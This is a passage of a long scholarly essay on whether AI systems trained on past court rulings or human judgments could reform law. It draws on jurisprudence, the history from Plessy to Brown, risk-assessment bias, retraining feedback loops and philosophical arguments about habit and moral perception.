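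Holmes held that the law consists of predictions of what courts will do. Grant and Wischik (2020), in *On the path to AI*, compare this idea with machine learning, because both use patterns in past experience to forecast new cases. If Holmes was right, an accurate model's forecasts of court decisions would be statements of the law.

Holmes's definition of law as prophecies of what courts will do suits people outside the court, but it is no use to a judge on the highest court, who has nobody else's decision to predict. Suppose she is deciding whether to overrule a precedent. Whether she and her colleagues keep it or overrule it, the correct prophecy will have been that they would do so. Both choices fit the definition equally well, so it cannot help her choose.

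A model's forecast doesn't help a judge decide whether her court should keep ruling as it has, because the forecast only summarizes its past behavior. If she treats the forecast as an instruction, she follows the pattern only because it exists. A judge on a lower court can at least predict what the court above will do, but someone on the higher court eventually faces the same question.

Davis (2018) argues in *Law Without Mind* that the right theory of law depends on why someone is asking. A self-driving car company that wants to know whether it will be liable for a death needs a prediction, and a program may one day predict better than any lawyer. But if the company also believes it has a moral duty to obey the law, and the law is open to several readings, it has to decide which reading is best. Davis thinks this requires moral judgment, and he leaves open whether a program could ever make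 such judgments.

Holmes told judges that they had a duty to weigh social advantage, and that they often did so without noticing, behind reasoning that looked purely logical. He found it revolting that a rule should persist from "blind imitation of the past" after the grounds for it had vanished. He defined law as a prophecy of what courts will do because that is what a client needs to know. Citing him to show that courts should follow a predictor confuses this definition with his advice to judges.

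### Judging when precedent is not enough

The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that predicting behavior isn't enough to understand even ordinary rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he imagines an observer who watches a traffic signal and learns that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. For the drivers, the red light is a reason to stop, and they criticize anyone who drives through it. The observer could predict the traffic perfectly without understanding this attitude, which Hart calls the internal point of view.

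Hart also explains how a legal system can change in an orderly way. Besides rules that tell people what to do, a legal system has rules about those rules. Rules of change, for instance, let legislatures make and repeal law, and a "rule of recognition" lets officials identify which rules are valid. But rules use general words, whose meaning is uncertain at the edges. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Hart argues that existing law does not settle such cases, so judges have discretion and must choose, somewhat as a legislator would. His account shows how judges can lawfully make new law, but it gives them little help in deciding what that law should be.

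Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, denied that judges have this kind of discretion. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he compares them to novelists who each add a chapter to a shared book. A new chapter has to fit what came before, and where several continuations would fit, the author should choose the one that makes the whole book best. A judge likewise looks for principles that both fit past decisions and justify them morally. The fit need not be perfect, so a judge can reject a precedent as a mistake if it conflicts with the principles behind the rest of the law.

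Dworkin's approach depends heavily on past practice but still permits a break with it. It involves finding principles that fit past decisions and judging how good those principles are. A learning algorithm can do something like the first task, which resembles finding a function that fits data. The second task is different, because the number of decisions that follow a principle does not measure how good it is. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, with the time and ability to test every reading against the entire legal record. Davis uses the same name for an imaginary program that predicts better than every lawyer, but Dworkin's Hercules was not a predictor.

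Cardozo, himself a judge, wrote that some judges match a new case against a set of sample cases, as if comparing colors, and apply the rule of the nearest one. He added that if this were all judging involved, the judge with the best card index would be the wisest. The nearest-neighbor classifier, one of the simplest machine-learning methods, works the same way.

He thought that most cases before his own court could reasonably be decided in only one way. In many others, the law was clear and only its application was in doubt. In the small share that remained, the judge had to make law in the gaps left by statutes and precedents, and these decisions would shape future law. Accuracy scores therefore need careful interpretation. If one case in twenty is of this last kind, a predictor could get all of them wrong and still score 95%.

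In those cases, Cardozo told judges to follow the community's accepted morality rather than their own. A judge who considers theater-going a sin should not write that view into the law. But when a community tolerates practices that its own considered standards condemn, the judge may hold it to those standards, which is a form of immanent criticism. In a passage that Dunman quotes in *Old Books and Old Justices*, Cardozo adds that judges learn which interests matter more as legislators do, "from life itself". His advice is hard to apply when the community is divided or when its accepted morality is itself wrong.

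### From *Plessy* to *Brown*

The campaign against legal segregation used all five means of change. It also shows what a forecaster could have known at each stage, although the forecasts below are inferences from earlier decisions and not results from a real model.

In 1892 Homer Plessy sat in a whites-only railway car in Louisiana, and a private detective arrested him. A citizens' committee in New Orleans had arranged the arrest to test the state's segregation law. A system trained on earlier outcomes would have predicted that Plessy would lose. The Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on discrimination in trains and theaters in 1883, and had upheld a Mississippi law on separate railway cars in 1890. There were a few contrary signs, such as an 1880 decision against a law that kept black men off juries.

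Plessy lost by seven votes to one in 1896. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, calling the Constitution "color-blind", an image Plessy's lawyer Albion Tourgée had used in his brief. Harlan also predicted that the ruling would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott*.

Harlan's dissent was now part of the record, but for decades court rulings gave little sign that anyone would adopt it. In 1899 Harlan wrote a unanimous opinion that let a Georgia county close its black high school while still supporting one for white girls. In 1927 the Court unanimously allowed Mississippi to exclude a Chinese American girl from a white school. A system that made predictions from past outcomes would have given a challenge to school segregation almost no chance.

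In the 1930s the University of Missouri refused to admit Lloyd Gaines to its law school because he was black, and the state offered to pay his fees elsewhere. The text of earlier opinions was a better guide to how the Supreme Court would rule than the outcomes, which favored Missouri. In a 1914 case about railway sleeping cars, Justice Charles Evans Hughes had written that low demand among black passengers was no excuse for denying any of them equal facilities. The passengers still lost because they had not shown that the law had harmed them personally, so a dataset of outcomes would have recorded the case as a defeat. In 1938 Hughes, by then chief justice, used similar reasoning to hold that Missouri had to offer Gaines a legal education within the state.

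The record of past decisions did not determine which case to bring. Charles Hamilton Houston, a lawyer for the civil-rights organization NAACP, had decided to start with graduate and law schools because Southern states had almost none for black students, new ones would be expensive, and judges knew from experience what a law school provides. Houston could win by asking the courts to enforce the "equal" in "separate but equal". Gaines, the plaintiff, disappeared in 1939 and never enrolled.

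Heman Sweatt applied to the University of Texas law school in 1946, and Texas responded by opening a separate law school for Black students. *Gaines* suggested that a state would lose if it offered nothing, but left open whether a new separate school would be enough. A predictor had no close precedent in Sweatt's favor, but the Court's rulings on other racial issues supported his side. It had ended whites-only primary elections in 1944, and in 1948 it had stopped courts from enforcing racial restrictions on home sales.

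In June 1950 the justices unanimously ordered Texas to admit Sweatt. They compared the two schools' libraries and teaching staff, but also considered qualities that nobody could measure and no new school could match, such as reputation and the influence of former students.

On the same day, the Court decided the case of George McLaurin, a doctoral student. The University of Oklahoma had admitted him but made him sit apart in class, the library and the cafeteria. He had the same teachers and books as everyone else, so a system that had learned "the state loses when facilities are unequal" would have predicted a win for Oklahoma. The Court ruled unanimously for McLaurin because the separation made it harder for him to study and exchange views with other students. It did not overrule *Plessy*, but a state could now hardly ever meet that decision's standard in graduate education.

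Much had changed outside the case record since *Gaines*. Only two of the justices who decided that case were still on the Court, and Presidents Roosevelt and Truman had appointed all nine sitting justices. The federal government now argued against segregation in court, but a dataset of outcomes would not show the government's position unless its designer thought to include it.

After these victories the NAACP, with Thurgood Marshall leading its litigation, stopped asking for equal facilities and attacked segregation itself. A forecaster in 1953 faced two conflicting patterns. Black students had won the latest graduate school cases, but nobody had persuaded the Supreme Court to reject segregation in primary schools. There were further signs of change in the lower courts. In Kansas the judges found that segregation harmed black children but upheld it because they considered *Plessy* binding.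 A Delaware court ordered white schools to admit black plaintiffs because the black schools were worse.

The Court heard argument in *Brown* in December 1952 and again in December 1953, according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*. The justices were divided after the first hearing. Chief Justice Fred Vinson died before the second, and his replacement, Earl Warren, worked to unite the justices behind one opinion. No record of past decisions could have contained Vinson's death, and nobody knows how he would have voted in the end.

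The unanimous ruling in May 1954 went beyond *Sweatt*. According to Constitutional Law Reporter (2012), the Court held that segregated public schools deny black children equal opportunity even if the buildings and other "tangible" factors are equal. It relied partly on psychological research, including work by Kenneth Clark, who with Mamie Clark had studied how black children chose between black and white dolls. Warren wrote that "modern authority" amply supported the finding of harm, whatever psychologists knew in 1896 (quoted in Milestone Documents' *Brown v. Board of Education*). The use of this research remains controversial, and Teaching American History's *Brown v. Board of Education* criticizes the Court for relying on questionable studies instead of precedent or constitutional history.

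Even then, as Teaching American History points out, the Court did not expressly overrule all of *Plessy*. It extended the ruling to other public places in a series of later orders, with almost no explanation. The outcome labels would not have shown the reform either, because the Court's final orders in the school cases, in 1955, reversed the Kansas judgment and affirmed the Delaware one on the same principle.

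Hart could say that the phrase "equal protection of the laws" left the justices in *Brown* a choice, and Dworkin could say that they corrected a mistake that violated the Constitution's own principle of equality. The answer under Cardozo's test is less certain, because slightly more than half of Americans approved of the decision in a 1954 Gallup poll, but most white Southerners did not.

By 1950 a careful reader of the opinions could have seen that "separate but equal" was weakening, so the record contained evidence of the coming reform. But plaintiffs and their lawyers had created much of that evidence by choosing which cases to bring. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the 1914 opinion and forget the many others that led to no reform.

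### How judges regard their own mistakes

In *Judicial Moral Prophecy*, Daniel Rice argues that modern American judges are inconsistent because they condemn their predecessors in moral terms, yet many deny that they may consider how later generations will remember their own rulings. The Supreme Court has called the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, which it upheld in 1944, "morally repugnant", and Justice Neil Gorsuch has described *Plessy* and *Dred Scott* as "grotesque". But when the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the majority wrote that it had no authority to let society's response affect the decision, even if it could foresee that response.

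Rice argues that skilled legal reasoning will not save the reputation of a ruling that society comes to find shameful. *Plessy* was a routine application of existing doctrine, and few people today care how well the Court reasoned. He therefore wants judges to consider, alongside ordinary legal arguments, whether a decision is likely to bring shame later. He finds that some already do, including at least eight who predicted between 2003 and 2014 that later generations would be ashamed of bans on same-sex marriage. He finds four such opinions at the Supreme Court, all dissents, including Harlan's. Unlike a lawyer following Holmes, who predicts what courts will do, Rice's judge treats predicted public condemnation as a reason to decide differently.

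Predictions about legal change are often wrong. One senator thought that repealing Prohibition was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. People also tend to predict that their own side will win. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that a decision protecting one method of abortion would come to be ranked with *Dred Scott*, and critics of the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion predicted the same of that ruling.

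Rice replies that judges already forecast the effects of their rulings without being certain, and that a society rarely revives a practice it has come to abhor. The second point shows that condemnation tends to last, but not that anyone can predict it. Harlan's success is also weak evidence that they can, because people remember the dissents that later generations vindicated.

### Human courts as a standard of comparison

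Human judges have a poor record on reform. Seven of the eight justices who decided *Plessy* accepted segregation, and the Court took 58 years to reject it in schools, in *Brown*. It has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision that allowed states to sterilize people they considered mentally unfit. Courts must also wait for someone to bring a case, and they depend on others to carry out their orders. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one in a hundred black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The share rose quickly only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the government withhold money from segregated schools.

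A comparison between machines and judges should therefore use ordinary judges, not Harlan at his best. A model that sided with the majority in *Plessy* would have failed, but so did almost all the justices. It would also be unfair to compare one model with the whole campaign that led to *Brown*, which needed plaintiffs, lawyers, researchers and new judges over several decades. A better test would be whether such a campaign goes better or worse with the model's help.

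Willingness to depart from accepted practice is not a merit in itself, either. In *Dred Scott* the Court denied citizenship to black Americans and also declared unconstitutional a limit on the spread of slavery that Congress had adopted in 1820.

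## The view that prediction preserves the status quo

Many lawyers and philosophers think that a system trained on past practice will carry accepted norms forward, good and bad alike, and so cannot reform them. Their case starts from an assumption behind every prediction, that history will repeat itself unless someone intervenes. Mayson (2019) makes this point in *Bias In, Bias Out*, and compares prediction to a mirror because it projects patterns in past data into the future.

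Mayson writes about software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Nobody has a full record of who committed past crimes, so most of these tools forecast arrests. In 2017, the American police forces that reported their figures cleared 45.6% of violent offenses and 17.6% of property offenses by arrest. If the police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct, the software will correctly forecast more arrests for black defendants and rate them as riskier.

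Developers can adjust the forecasts, but Mayson argues that this replaces one disparity with another. The criminologist Richard Berk altered juvenile-justice data so that a model would predict violent rearrests at the same rate for black and white teenagers. The model then missed 92% of the violent rearrests among the white teenagers and 98% among the black teenagers. Most violent crime takes place within racial groups, so black victims would have suffered more of the harm.

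Mayson points out that a person who predicts crime from experience also relies on the past, only with vaguer data. Her argument counts against relying on any prediction, human or machine, and gives no reason to prefer a human forecaster.

### Forecasts and new rules

Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who has worked on legal reasoning for decades, argues that learning algorithms rely on past decisions, whereas judges make law for future cases. When a court decides a hard case, it makes a rule for later courts to follow. The rule may narrow an old category or give weight to a fact that no earlier court considered, and lawyers then read the earlier cases differently. An algorithm that finds the rule best fitting those earlier cases may therefore find one that the court is about to replace.

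Bench-Capon also describes a dilemma about bias. A system that predicts biased decisions has to reproduce the bias to score well, although everyone agrees that courts should not be biased. Accuracy is the wrong measure for a new rule, which succeeds if later courts accept it and find its justification persuasive. A well-known 2016 model predicted 79% of outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights, but its only explanations were lists of influential words. One list, for violations of the right to a fair trial, included "January", "February" and "September". Language models now write fluent legal reasons, so the complaint about explanations is out of date, but the dilemma about bias remains because it follows from the goal of matching past outcomes.

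Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine people discovering that the US Chief Justice is a machine, and ask whether it would matter that a machine had decided landmark cases. Kerr thinks it would. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, he draws on Hart to argue that machines can learn from data what is, but not what ought to be. The law professor Ryan Calo adds that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott*, but would not have known decades later that the decision was wrong.

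Kerr's point is logically sound for a record of outcomes, because no conclusion about how courts should rule follows from such a record without a premise about fairness or harm. But a language model's training text contains many such premises, including those in centuries of arguments against slavery. Kerr could reply that for the model these are only more facts about what people wrote. That may show that the model does not accept the premises, but it can still apply one to a rule and conclude that the rule is unjust.

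The law professor Eugene Volokh would accept a machine as a judge, regardless of how it reaches its decisions, if a panel of human readers found its opinions at least as good as those of human judges. But he told Axios that people may need to step in when a case calls for developing the law.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the comparison with mirrors to AI in general. She argues that these systems reflect the values that dominate their data, while problems such as climate change require people to develop virtues they do not yet have. People who rely on the systems for guidance are therefore relying on past values. Her warning is strongest when applied to people who treat a system's answers as wisdom. But the comparison understates what the systems can produce, because a model, unlike a mirror, can combine ideas from writers who never read one another.

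### When a system produces its own evidence

In *The Un-Modeled World*, Fagan (2022) finds it reassuring that machines learn from the past. He argues that human innovation keeps making legal models out of date, so they cannot take over areas of law that change quickly. He relies on the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who showed that learning requires a detectable pattern and a context that stays similar enough for the pattern to recur. As an analogy, Fagan imagines a champion of the board game Go changing the rules so that players can capture pieces only at the edges of the board. The champion would easily beat the program AlphaGo until its developers retrained it.

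A system's forecasts of court rulings can be tested only while people continue to make the decisions. A weather forecaster who is wrong finds out the next day, but a court that adopts a system's forecast as its ruling makes the forecast come true, so the ruling can't show whether the system was wrong.

The court in the earlier example refused 90 of 100 similar claims and granted 10. A system that always picks the likelier outcome refuses the next 100. If its developer retrains it on all the decisions, including its own, the share of grants in the training data falls from 10% to 5% (10 out of 200), and after another 100 refusals to 3.3% (10 out of 300). The system's decisions do not change, because it refused every claim from the start. But its accuracy, measured against the whole record, would rise from 90% to 95% and then to 96.7%, because its own earlier refusals would count as correct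 answers.

The record also becomes harder to change as claims accumulate. After the first 100 claims, 80 grants in a row would have raised the share of claims granted to half. After 300 claims, it would take 280. Delacroix describes a similar problem in Bayesian learning, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. Standard methods grow more certain with each observation, however surprising, until new evidence hardly affects them. Researchers have designed methods that always keep some uncertainty, so engineers can reduce this kind of rigidity.

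Giving more weight to recent cases helps a system detect changes in human judges' views, but it can make matters worse if the system itself made the recent decisions. Training on only the latest 100 decisions would then remove every grant from the data after one round. Sampling outcomes would keep the share of grants at 10% on average, but would not tend to increase it.

### Judges who change and systems that do not

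Human courts change partly because their judges do. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) use the term "value updating" for changes in the values that decision-makers apply. Individual judges grow older, learn new things and have experiences outside the law that no legislator planned. The bench also changes as judges retire, die or move to other work. Re and Solow-Niederman observe that the Supreme Court seemed to update its views almost at once after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and again after news of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib.

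If one fixed system decided most cases, courts would go on applying the values it had when its training ended. The campaign against segregation shows how much could be lost. Between *Gaines* and *Brown*, new appointments changed most of the Supreme Court without anyone having to admit a mistake. Software changes only when someone decides to update it, and Re and Solow-Niederman doubt that governments and programmers would easily agree on what to update or how to express it in code.

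Turnover is not enough to produce reform, however. None of the justices who decided *Plessy* was still on the Court in 1927, when it again accepted school segregation unanimously. New judges bring the values of their society and of the politicians who chose them, and for thirty years those values included segregation. Re and Solow-Niederman leave open whether deliberate updates to a system would be worse than this natural process. Unlike a judge's private change of heart, an update could at least be debated in public.

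They also expect AI to alter the law's values. In their terms, machines are good at codified justice, which applies standard rules uniformly, and worse at equitable justice, which leaves room for discretion and mercy. Some definitions of murder, for example, require a "malignant heart". If an AI system could decide criminal cases cheaply from measurable facts, legislators might drop this moral element because it slowed the system down. That would change the law, so the claim that such systems preserve the status quo is not quite accurate. But the change would not be a reform, because nobody would have judged the old definition unjust.

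### Courts that combine judges and machines

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that using a system to decide cases can keep the law from changing even when it handles only routine claims and human judges hear the difficult ones. Designers usually expect judges to override the system only in exceptional cases. But when a society's values shift, ordinary decisions become outdated, and no single case looks exceptional. Judges may also trust the system too much, lose skills they no longer practice, or follow its recommendations because departing from them attracts criticism.

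The example of the 100 claims shows how this could happen even if judges favor reform. Suppose human judges hear 20 of every 100 new claims, have come to think the old refusals unjust, and now grant all 20, while the system refuses the other 80. If the developer retrains the system on all decisions, including its own, the share of grants in the training data rises to 15% after one round and 16.7% after two. It can never exceed 20%, so the system keeps refusing claims. If the developer used only human decisions, the share would pass 50% in the fifth round and the system would start granting claims. The judges decide the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from the developer's choice of training data, which most judges would never hear about.

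Lock-in can also preserve a reading of the law that nobody seriously considered. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5 in the same scenarios. A police force that adopted either kind of program would have settled a question of interpretation, perhaps for many years.

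*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) explains why the meaning of a legal rule is hard to reopen once the rule is written as code. Ordinary legal texts use words such as "reasonable", whose meaning people can dispute before an independent court. A programmer who turns a rule into code has to settle its meaning in advance for every situation in which the code will be applied. Enactment, interpretation and application then happen in one step, and a person whose situation the programmer did not foresee has little to argue about. Legislators could allow appeals against unreasonable results, but this would bring back the ambiguity the code was supposed to remove.

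Hildebrandt's argument in that chapter is about rules fixed in code, and she expressly sets aside the prediction of judgments. In *Data-Driven Prediction of Judgment*, she argues that prediction may transform law's "mode of existence". The two risks need different remedies. Retraining a model does not change a rule that a programmer wrote by hand, and successful appeals correct a biased dataset only if somebody adds them to it.

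### The same argument about morality

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, largely from American crowd workers. Delphi learned, for example, that helping a friend is good but that helping a friend spread fake news is not. By the time a journal version appeared in 2025, developers had other ways of training models on moral questions, but Delphi remains a clear example of prediction because it was designed to match people's judgments.

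A project like Delphi in Britain in 1700 would have collected few objections to slavery, and a model that approved of the slave trade would have scored well. This example counts against using such a model to decide whether a common practice is wrong. It doesn't refute Delphi's developers, who presented the system as a model of what people think, not as a moral authority.

Ben Kenward and Thomas Sinclair develop this objection in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (2021). Drawing on psychological research, they argue that machines built to follow the moral consensus may reinforce it, partly because users may adopt the norms built into them. This matters most where the consensus is inadequate, as they think it is on the environment. They add that building in more progressive norms could also hold progress back, so either choice carries a risk. Their argument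 depends on how people respond to machines, so experiments could disprove it.

Delacroix objects that systems that infer values from behavior miss isolated acts of conscience. John Woolman, for instance, refused to write legal documents that passed slaves to new owners. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 clerks wrote such documents and only Woolman refused. Inverse reinforcement learning that allows for occasional mistakes, applied to the whole group, would infer that clerks saw nothing wrong with the documents and would treat Woolman's refusal as a mistake.

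A designer could avoid this by estimating each person's values separately. The system might then learn that Woolman objected to slavery, especially if it had more data on his conduct. But it would still have 999 sets of values opposed to his, and following the majority would give the wrong answer. Delacroix's objection therefore holds against methods that average people's behavior, and a designer who avoids averaging still needs a reason to favor Woolman's values.

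### Which systems the argument covers

Precedent is conservative too, as Crootof acknowledges. Courts follow past decisions so that people can plan their lives and judges treat like cases alike. Critics therefore have to show that courts using a system trained on past rulings would correct their mistakes even more slowly than the human courts that followed *Plessy* for decades, not just that the system would usually repeat those rulings.

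Retraining could make machine courts quicker to adapt. Crootof reports Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years as attitudes change, far more often than Supreme Court justices are replaced. She thinks this would work only if the law required regular updates and governments set aside money for them. In *Datengestützte Prognose justizieller Entscheidungen*, the German scholar Brodowski is more optimistic and thinks careful design can keep predictive tools from "petrifying the law".

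Even a well-funded update needs new evidence of what people now think, which must come from human decisions, surveys or writing. COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project on computational law, notes in a presentation that a model can trace only shifts in concepts or data that have already happened. A retrained system can follow a reform that people have begun, which is still useful because most courts spend most of their time applying changes that someone else made.

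A developer can also give the system a different objective. Re and Solow-Niederman consider programming an AI judge to depart from a rule when applying it would be unjust. They warn that this could lock in today's idea of equity unless someone revised it regularly. If a legislature chose the new objective, the system would be carrying out the legislature's reform.

The claim that prediction repeats the majority's past decisions holds for systems that learn outcomes and then choose the likeliest one, but it is much weaker for language models. A feature in The Nation (2026) predicts that AI will be just as biased as human judges because it can only repeat what it has absorbed. But a language model's training text includes dissents and protests along with rulings, and preference training can make the model favor answers that were rare in that text. Next-word prediction therefore does not by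 itself determine which norms a model will support, and researchers have begun to test this by having models decide cases.

The argument about value updating, by contrast, applies to any fixed system that makes binding decisions, however it was trained. A model with the best values of 2026 would still have those values in 2056, when people may have discovered something wrong with them. Crootof's argument is similarly broad, because judges can defer to a persuasive language model as easily as to a risk score. Both arguments concern how institutions use a system, so they do not show that such a system could never propose a reform.

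Some textualists could accept that AI judges would not reform the law and see this as an advantage. Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new republic in which human legislators write and reform the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can describe what they plan to do and learn exactly how Judge.AI would rule if the state prosecuted them. Kieffaber argues that predictability is the only real aim of textualism, so a consistent textualist must call this country a utopia.

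By predictability, Kieffaber means that people can work out their duties from a written text, not that the law continues past practice. A despot who always serves his own interests is easy to forecast, but his rule is not predictable in this sense. Judge.AI would abolish case law and decide from the statute, so the 90 earlier refusals would carry no weight. If the legislature voted to allow such claims, Judge.AI could grant them the next day, whereas a system trained only on outcomes would have no examples of the new law to learn from. The objection that prediction repeats past rulings therefore does not apply to Kieffaber's proposal.

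Another difficulty with his proposal is that textualists disagree about what texts mean. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, who both start from the words of a statute, reached opposite conclusions. Kieffaber asks readers to assume that Judge.AI interprets words perfectly, but in such a case its developers would have to decide what counts as perfect interpretation.

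Another problem with leaving reform to legislators is that the people who need it may have little influence over them. In the decades before *Brown*, Southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting, and Southern senators blocked civil-rights bills in Congress. The families in *Brown* went to court because the legislatures that could have ended school segregation had imposed it.

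## The view that reform needs someone who can be dissatisfied

Suppose a machine had written the opinion in *Brown*, word for word, and the Supreme Court had issued it in May 1954. The machine would not have been repeating the past, because the opinion declared school segregation unconstitutional. Several philosophers and lawyers think that something would still have been missing. Some argue that reform depends on someone who can be disturbed by an accepted norm, and others that a legal decision has to rest on a kind of reason or moral judgment that no machine can supply.

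Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates this worry from more familiar ones. He calls bias, error and secrecy "easy" problems because people can imagine what would solve them. The "hard" problem is whether machine-made law would deserve to count as law even if the machine reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. In 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, said he had put a paragraph by ChatGPT into a judgment. Birss already knew what the paragraph should say, but the hard problem arises when no human has worked out the answer.

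### Habit and surprise

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could not originate anything. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that computers often surprised him. Delacroix thinks Turing answered too quickly, because people use "surprise" for two things. One is any event that someone failed to predict. A machine can easily register this kind of surprise, as a language model does in training whenever it rated the next word improbable. The other is an event that makes someone reconsider how she understands the world or her place in it.

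Delacroix argues that this deeper surprise depends on habit. A habit forms when a repeated action or thought slips out of awareness, so that noticing it again takes effort. According to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, the brain also stores the bodily feelings that went with the action, and those feelings later steer behavior. Breaking a habit can therefore hurt, as people who give up smoking find. Delacroix thinks that habits are also at the root of most people's moral views. Her argument has four premises:

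1. Ethics is always unfinished, so anyone who acts on moral values must be able to change them.
2. People change deeply held values largely when a surprise breaks a habit that bodily feeling has anchored.
3. Machines have no such habits, so they would revise their values by calculation alone.
4. Ways of changing that differ this much will lead to different values.

She concludes that an independent machine's moral outlook would drift away from that of people, probably until people could no longer understand it.

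John Woolman describes the deeper kind of surprise in his journal. His employer had sold an enslaved woman and suddenly asked him to write the bill of sale while the buyer waited. Woolman felt uneasy but wrote it, then told both men that he thought slaveholding was inconsistent with Christianity. He could no longer treat such a task as routine, and when another man later asked him for a similar document, he refused.

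Delacroix expects machines to change their values more easily than people do, because no habits would hold them back, and she fears reforms that people cannot follow. The philosopher Regina Rini compares such machines to teenagers and thinks people should accept their strange moral choices as long as the machines can give intelligible reasons. Delacroix doubts that the reasons would stay intelligible. They disagree partly about what would happen, which nobody has been able to observe.

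Someone who thinks ethics has a final answer might welcome the drift. Nick Bostrom has discussed building a superintelligence that understands moral rightness better than people do, and such a machine might depart from human values because they were wrong. Delacroix replies that people who let a machine decide how they should live would lose the ability to ask that question, and with it the possibility of living ethically.

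Delacroix's argument is weakest where she infers that systems that change differently from people will come to hold different values. People already reach the same moral view by different routes, one by meeting a victim and another by noticing an inconsistency. Current language models get their values largely from human writing and human raters, and developers keep retraining them, so a large drift from human values would require a system that nobody corrects. Delacroix wrote before such chatbots existed, and she supports this inference with an analysis of habit rather than experiments.

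A less speculative part of her argument concerns people who leave moral questions to machines. She calls this taking a "moral holiday" and warns that they may lose the ability to question their own practices. Legal officials can lose this ability without machines. Delacroix quotes G. K. Chesterton's remark that the horrible thing about judges and policemen is not wickedness or stupidity but that "they have got used to it", so that they see only "the usual man in the usual place". As early evidence of the effect of machines, Avery cites a 2025 study by Adriana Salatino and colleagues, in which people tended to defer to AI in morally difficult decisions and took less responsibility for the outcome. The study supports a short-term effect but does not show whether the ability declines over years.

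Delacroix has since written more on habit and judicial practice, including the book *Habitual Ethics?* (2022). Van Grunsven's *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026) places this work in the minority of legal philosophy that studies how judges perceive the people before them. In a 2025 article, Delacroix suggests that conversation with language models could encourage a "spirit of enquiry" in lawyers and judges. Her view of machines is therefore not wholly negative, since a system without habits of its own may still unsettle a judge's habits.

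### Seeing other people justly

Janna van Grunsven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, builds on Iris Murdoch's idea that moral change begins with seeing other people more justly. She defines moral perception as seeing people as beings with inner lives who matter. It is usually effortless, as when a parent feels a child shivering and bundles the child up, but it also fails constantly. For example, researchers, therapists and officials have long seen autistic people's gestures as meaningless. Devices that let nonspeaking people express themselves have since helped others recognize these people's rich mental lives. Murdoch calls such progress "an endless task", because people keep changing and any fixed picture of them soon misleads.

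Van Grunsven uses enactivism, the theory that perception belongs to living beings with needs, to explain why a machine could not take part. On this theory, a hungry animal perceives an apple as something to eat, not as a red object to which it later assigns a value. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held instead that perception supplies neutral facts, which separate mental processes evaluate. If he was right, a court could in principle collect the facts of a case and have a machine evaluate them. Enactivism implies that a system would not perceive any of those facts as important if nothing could affect it.

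Van Grunsven starts from the premise that law at its best helps people perceive one another more justly, partly through encounters in which a judge has to respond to a particular person. Automation removes many of these encounters and replaces the person with measurable data, which cannot include everything about a life that might matter. She concludes that automating court decisions would weaken one of the ways law supports moral progress.

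She bases the premise about law partly on the work of the philosopher Jay Bernstein, who ties the origins of the rule of law to a growing revulsion at state torture. He argues that people came to see prisoners' bodies differently and that legal protections expressed that change. She also mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But she acknowledges that law can lead people to see others as less than human, as the Nuremberg Laws did, so the premise describes an ideal for law, not what law always does.

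The importance of encounters is harder to establish. The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar argues that looking a citizen in the eye can make a judge set aside abstract legal categories for a moment. Courts can lose this effect even without AI. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 led to guidelines so mechanical that federal officials wrote a program, ASSYST, to apply them. But appeal courts have made major reforms without such encounters. The families in *Brown* had witnesses at their trials, while the justices worked from the record and the lawyers' written and oral arguments. Encounters may help produce the evidence for a reform even if the judges who finally decide never have them.

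Van Grunsven also presents strong evidence against relying on human perception. In March 1990, disabled protesters left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to demand a civil-rights law. Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act that year, requiring employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Citing a 2000 article by the legal scholar Matthew Diller, van Grunsven reports that employers won 92% of cases in the ten years after the act's implementation. The employment rules took effect only in 1992, so the figure must cover a shorter period or start from a different date.

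Employers often settle strong claims, which leaves weaker ones for the courts, so a high rate of employer victories does not prove that judges misperceived disabled people. But Congress decided that the Supreme Court had read the Americans with Disabilities Act too narrowly, and in 2008 it amended the law to reject those readings. Human discretion can therefore undo much of a reform that legislators have already made, and a system trained on those rulings would have learned to expect the employer to win.

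Van Grunsven replies that automation would not solve this problem. If protesters believed that their actions would not move any judge, they would have less reason to protest, and the law would lose one of its sources of change. This reply is most convincing for a court system with almost no human oversight. Congress responded to the Capitol protest, and it could respond to another even if machines decided individual claims. A machine that applied the act as written might also have treated many disabled workers better than the judges of the 1990s did. Her argument gives a reason to keep encounters somewhere in the legal system, but not necessarily in every case.

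### The right result without the right reason

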